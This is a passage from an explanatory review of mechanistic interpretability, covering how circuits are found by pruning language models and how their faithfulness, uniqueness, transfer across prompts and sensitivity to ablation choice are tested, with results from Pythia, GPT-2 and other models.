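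The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because GPUs work best on solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model, and they had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and used the map to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

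### Whether the small circuits are faithful

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a critique by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeats the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. But the circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

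In one test, the researcher used pruning to look for a circuit for a meaningless task that a model would have no reason to learn. The circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening that contained a man's name, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one that contained a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but since pruning can find a circuit even for a meaningless task, finding one doesn't prove that the model performs the task this way.

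Another test compared two rules for choosing the last word of sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model could choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or the one that doesn't match the second. Both rules work when the names have different genders, and the researcher used only such sentences for pruning. Only the first rule works when the names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun 81% probability on same-gender sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

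Normalisation may explain part of this. Pruning reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. A few nodes can therefore produce the right answer even if they contributed little to it in the full model. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value led to much larger circuits. It improved results on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

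The critique doesn't show that the original circuits were wrong. Its models were smaller, and it replaced discarded activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had also warned that their circuits were not fully faithful by a stricter standard, under which any discarded node should be able to take any value it normally has.

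They also had some evidence from the unpruned models. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause an error. The full model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low loss, because they used the circuit to predict a failure that the pruning search had not selected for.

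In the comments on the critique, one commenter, who refers to "our experiments" and is probably one of the OpenAI researchers, agrees that the critique clearly shows nodes behaving differently after pruning. This commenter had generally found smaller circuits with averages than with zeros, the opposite of the critique's result. The two sets of experiments therefore differ in some way that neither side explains.

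The other commenter suggests that a search can succeed through its choice of what to ablate. Suppose the kept nodes produce a logit difference of 1.0, and one discarded node normally lowers it by 3.0. If that node stays active while the nodes that normally offset it are ablated, the difference falls to −2.0 and the circuit fails. Ablating everything outside the circuit hides this problem. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. The adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

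*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This supports training with sparse weights, which the critique doesn't reject. The paper examines individual weights rather than pruned circuits, so it doesn't address the objection to the pruning method.

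### A procedure for pruning

These results suggest the following order of decisions:

1. Choose the unit. To change or shrink a network, remove nodes. To explain a behaviour, remove nodes first and then edges between the remaining ones. Inside MLP blocks, use neuron activations rather than the numbers in the output vector.
2. Set a limit on the total damage before looking at the scores, using the output measure that matters for the task. A limit on each edge doesn't control the total.
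3. Rank the parts by the absolute size of their scores and find the smallest set that stays within the limit when everything else is ablated together. If damage rises steadily as more parts go, repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes finds the cut among 80,581 edges in about 17 tests.
4. Compare the damage from removing all the discarded parts with the sum of their separate effects. If the two are similar, a single round of pruning is probably enough.
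5. If the joint damage is much larger, remove the lowest-scoring half, recalculate the scores and repeat. Five rounds reduce 80,581 edges to about 2,500, and with attribution patching they take about as much computation as 20 forward passes per prompt pair. Learned masks are the more expensive alternative when many parts can replace one another.
6. Use hard removal for a circuit, because an edge at 30% strength still carries information. Use soft pruning to change behaviour, and stop where further shrinking costs more accuracy than it is worth.
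7. Repeat the search with a slightly higher and a slightly lower limit. Report the number of parts kept along with their share, the limit and the measured damage, so that others can compare networks of different sizes.

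## Checking that a pruned circuit is right

A circuit can do well in one test and still be a poor account of the model. It may include edges the model doesn't need, or it may work only on the prompts used to find it. Researchers can look for such problems in this order:

1. Run the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, to test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.
2. Ablate the circuit and keep everything else, to test whether it is necessary.
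3. Repeat both tests with random circuits of the same size.
4. Run the circuit on fresh inputs.
5. Repeat the search on new samples of data and compare the resulting circuits.

Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 when every component is ablated. This table gives invented results for one circuit, scored with the faithfulness formula from the first section:

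| What stays active | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 3.3 | 0.80 |
| Everything except the circuit | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| A random circuit of equal size | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Everything except a random circuit | 3.8 | 0.94 |
| The circuit, on fresh inputs | 3.2 | 0.77 |

This circuit passes the first four checks. Arora and colleagues define a circuit's completeness as the score for everything except the circuit, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

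If the circuit alone scored 0.30, it would be missing something the behaviour needs. If the model still scored 0.70 without the circuit, other components could produce the behaviour too, either because they always do or because they compensate after the ablation. If removing random edges did as much damage as removing the circuit, the test would measure only general damage to the model. If the circuit's score fell to 0.35 on new inputs, the search would have overfitted its examples. If a repeated search returned mostly different edges, the circuit would be one of several possible answers.

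An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.5, and the empty model's is zero on both. The full model and the circuit both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100% if the logit differences are averaged before scoring. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found that the choice between these two methods substantially changed the score of the GPT-2 circuit for the two-name task. The circuit's scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

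### Random circuits and circuits for other tasks

The 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from the Pythia models passed the basic checks. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on held-out examples. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six. Each circuit also outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of edges. This last check is easy to pass because edges chosen at random from the whole graph seldom form complete paths from input to output.

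Random edges are a more useful control when researchers remove them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. On the two-name task, removing the resulting circuit left a median accuracy of 52%, while removing the same number of random edges left 98%. The circuit was necessary as a whole, although only 15% of its edges mattered individually. Seven circuits were small enough for every subset to be tested, and five of them contained a smaller circuit that was also faithful.

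A circuit can also beat random controls because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this on six tasks and five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. They then built each task's circuit from the components selected in at least half of its examples. On most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks.

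But ablating another task's circuit usually lowered accuracy almost as much. With EAP-IG scores, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did, and with RelP scores by 5.4 points more. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, even for unrelated tasks such as addition and school science questions.

Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Ablating the neurons in a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating those in another task's circuit, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. Anyone who claims that a circuit explains a particular task should therefore also ablate circuits for other tasks and check how much the circuit varies between examples.

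### Keeping edges or keeping whole nodes

Edge-level evaluation keeps only a circuit's selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of the nodes they come from. The difference can be large in a deep model. In Pythia-1.4b, a head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in each of the 23 later layers and one to the output. Source-level evaluation keeps all 392 even if the search selects only one of them. For a first-layer head in Pythia-70m, it keeps 46.

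Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges that their searches had found under all five input conditions. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points, from 12% to about 97%, in Pythia-1.4b. There was room for such a large gain because the shared edges were an incomplete circuit. The complete circuits from Pythia-1.4b already had an accuracy of 88% with only their selected edges, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points. Source-level evaluation is therefore most misleading for circuits that barely work, because it can make them look almost perfect.

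Keeping more edges doesn't always raise the score. When Miller and colleagues tested the GPT-2 circuit for the two-name task, keeping only its edges gave higher scores than keeping its nodes, and one version had a median well over 100%. They recommend testing a circuit in the form researchers use to describe it, so a circuit defined by edges should be tested at the edge level.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

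A circuit that passes all these tests may not be the only one that does. In very small networks, researchers can count the alternatives exactly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers to compute logic gates such as exclusive-or. They tested possible circuits one by one, with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit that always gave the right answer, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as a consistent set of logic gates.

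One network with three neurons per hidden layer contained 85 perfect circuits for exclusive-or. These circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. As the width increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. The counts from the width experiment are too low because they include only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

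This growth is partly because wider networks have more possible sets of edges. Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five increases the number of edges from 10 to 40, and the number of possible sets from 1,024 to about a trillion. If a perfect circuit can include or exclude any of ten harmless edges, it counts as 1,024 different circuits. Many of the alternatives may therefore be trivial variations, although Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. Training one network on several gates reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

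Large models have too many possible circuits to count, but researchers can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used learned masks to find a circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence.

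This result shows that the model's weights contain very different circuits that can do the task, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses both. Removing the smaller circuit left 93% of the other circuit's edges, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Edges outside the other circuit evidently interfered with it, since it worked perfectly when isolated. The search may also have contributed to this result, because it was designed partly to make the rest of the model fail. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that deeper and wider models have more valid circuits because the number of possible subgraphs grows so quickly.

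Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found alternatives within much smaller groups. The questions took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was Simba, which usually made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so every subset could be tested. Across three models, replacing all 12 activations changed the preferred answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, there were two groups with no neurons in common, and replacing the activations of either group was enough to change the answer.

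### Repeated searches on the Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits mean the model is doing something different. They kept the copying task the same but varied how common the words were, using four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four.

The table compares the overlap between pairs of circuits (the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one) with the overlap expected by chance. Two random circuits that each keep a share p of the edges have about p² of the edges in common and 2p − p² in at least one, so their overlap is about p/(2 − p).

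| Model | Expected by chance | Repeated searches, same frequency range | Different frequency ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 18% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 7% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410m | 2% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1b | 5% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1% | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Changing the words altered the circuits only slightly more than repeating the search did. Overlap was lowest in Pythia-1.4b, but its circuits also kept the smallest share of the edges. Relative to chance, its circuits overlapped much more than those of Pythia-70m.

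The researchers then added the edges that appeared for only one frequency range to the shared edges. This helped with words of every frequency, whereas edges that did something specific to rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points on the words used to find them and by 73 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the other models, 81% to 96% of the benefit carried over.

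Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the complete circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five did much worse, keeping only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. To see why, suppose a behaviour needs edge A and either B or C. Three searches return A and B, and two return A and C. All five circuits work, but they share only A, which can't do the task alone. Keeping the edges found by at least three searches gives A and B, which together can do the task.

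The circuit found for a task may therefore be one of many that work, and a single search can't distinguish the edges every circuit needs from those that other edges could replace. The model doesn't necessarily have a separate mechanism for each circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final token with the stream from another prompt, the four larger models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The result was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used words from the same frequency range.

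When the main tests were repeated on a task where verbs had to agree with their subjects, 94% to 99% of the benefit from range-specific edges carried over to other words. Edges found under most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

### Detecting a real difference

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed, before the circuit search began, that the two rules depended on different components in those six models.

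The tests found the difference in all six models. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules. Edges specific to one rule didn't improve accuracy on the other and, on average, slightly reduced it. The models had only four layers and the rules used clearly separate components, so these results don't show that the tests would detect a subtler difference in a pretrained model.

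### Testing circuits on other prompt variants

Changing how common a prompt's words are doesn't change its structure. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the wording, the complexity or the type of content. For example, one version of the two-name task used three people. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested that circuit on related variants. They counted a test as a failure only if the circuit was less faithful than the one found for the tested variant by more than the sampling noise.

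| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one of the large failures, a Qwen circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, which agrees with the Pythia results for the same kind of task. Whether a circuit transfers therefore seems to depend on whether the new prompt requires a different computation.

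The 86 pairs where only one circuit transferred are harder to interpret, because one variant may need all the components the other needs plus a few more. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words had 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words had 72% accuracy on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, not to a separate mechanism. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms.

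High faithfulness on a varied dataset doesn't rule out such a mixture. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using equal numbers of addition problems and questions about boxes. In Llama, its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit mostly combined these two, since 98% of its edges belonged to at least one of them. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their edge scores before the search and treating each group as a possible mechanism to test.

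Even simple addition may not be a single task for a model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 types of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. The edge rankings formed about five groups and differed depending on whether the first or second number was longer. Reversing the order of the numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. However, Sun did not test whether a circuit for one type of problem worked on others, and the Pythia results show that different edges can do the same job.

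### The choice of ablation

All these tests replace the ablated activations with other values, and the choice of replacement can reverse the result. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method. The GPT-2 circuit scored 87% in its original test, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

One example is a tiny transformer built to calculate the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing the edge's signal with one from another input of that length changes nothing, so by this test the edge isn't part of the circuit. Setting the signal to zero removes the position information, so by that test it is. Either answer can be right, depending on whether working out the positions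 counts as part of the task.

Yavuz found the same problem in 2026 in a trained language model that had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the difference between the logits of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on a constant signal from these neurons, which neither the comparison with random neurons nor the test on other questions had revealed. There was no evidence that the neurons contained information about any particular capital.

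The choice of ablation may matter more in large models, where circuits usually keep a smaller share of the edges. *Circuit Condensation* finds circuits using activations from corrupted prompts, then tests some of them with mean ablation. On a Python documentation completion task, circuits from two models fell to zero accuracy, while one from a third model kept 92%. The circuits that still worked under a different ablation generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that circuits are more sensitive to the choice of ablation when more edges are ablated.

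Bayat Makou and colleagues had also used corrupted prompts to find their circuits, whose average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across the five models. Under mean ablation the range was 14% to 68%, and under zero ablation the circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance. The circuits therefore can't perform the task by themselves. This doesn't prove that the selected edges are wrong, because the search never required the circuits to work without the constant signals from other components.

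### Comparing circuits from models of different sizes

A comparison across model sizes can easily confuse a difference between models with a difference in testing. To avoid this, researchers should report:

- What counts as a node and an edge, and how many of each the full graph contains.
- The output measure for the full model, the empty model and the circuit, so that others can recalculate faithfulness, and how much the scores vary between prompts.
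- The replacement values, the inputs they came from and the token positions affected, along with results for at least one other kind of ablation.
- The smallest circuit that reaches the same faithfulness in every model, such as 0.80 or 0.90.
- Edge-level results, with source-level results beside them if earlier studies used those.
- The damage from removing the circuit, an equally large random set and circuits for other tasks.
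- The number of searches, the overlap between their results and the overlap expected by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
- Any upper limit on the effect of components the search may have missed.

Repeated searches should change one thing at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates variation caused by a new data sample from that caused by a different corrupted prompt or different settings. More data can reduce the variation due to sampling, but it can't determine which ablation or setting to use.

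Results for each model should also appear separately, because pooling them can create relationships that don't exist within any one model. Across all the Pythia circuits, the share of edges common to every condition correlated at 0.96 with circuit size as a share of the graph, but within individual models the correlation averaged 0.01. The pooled figure mainly reflected differences between the five models, so it was no help in predicting which of two circuits from the same model would share more edges with the others.
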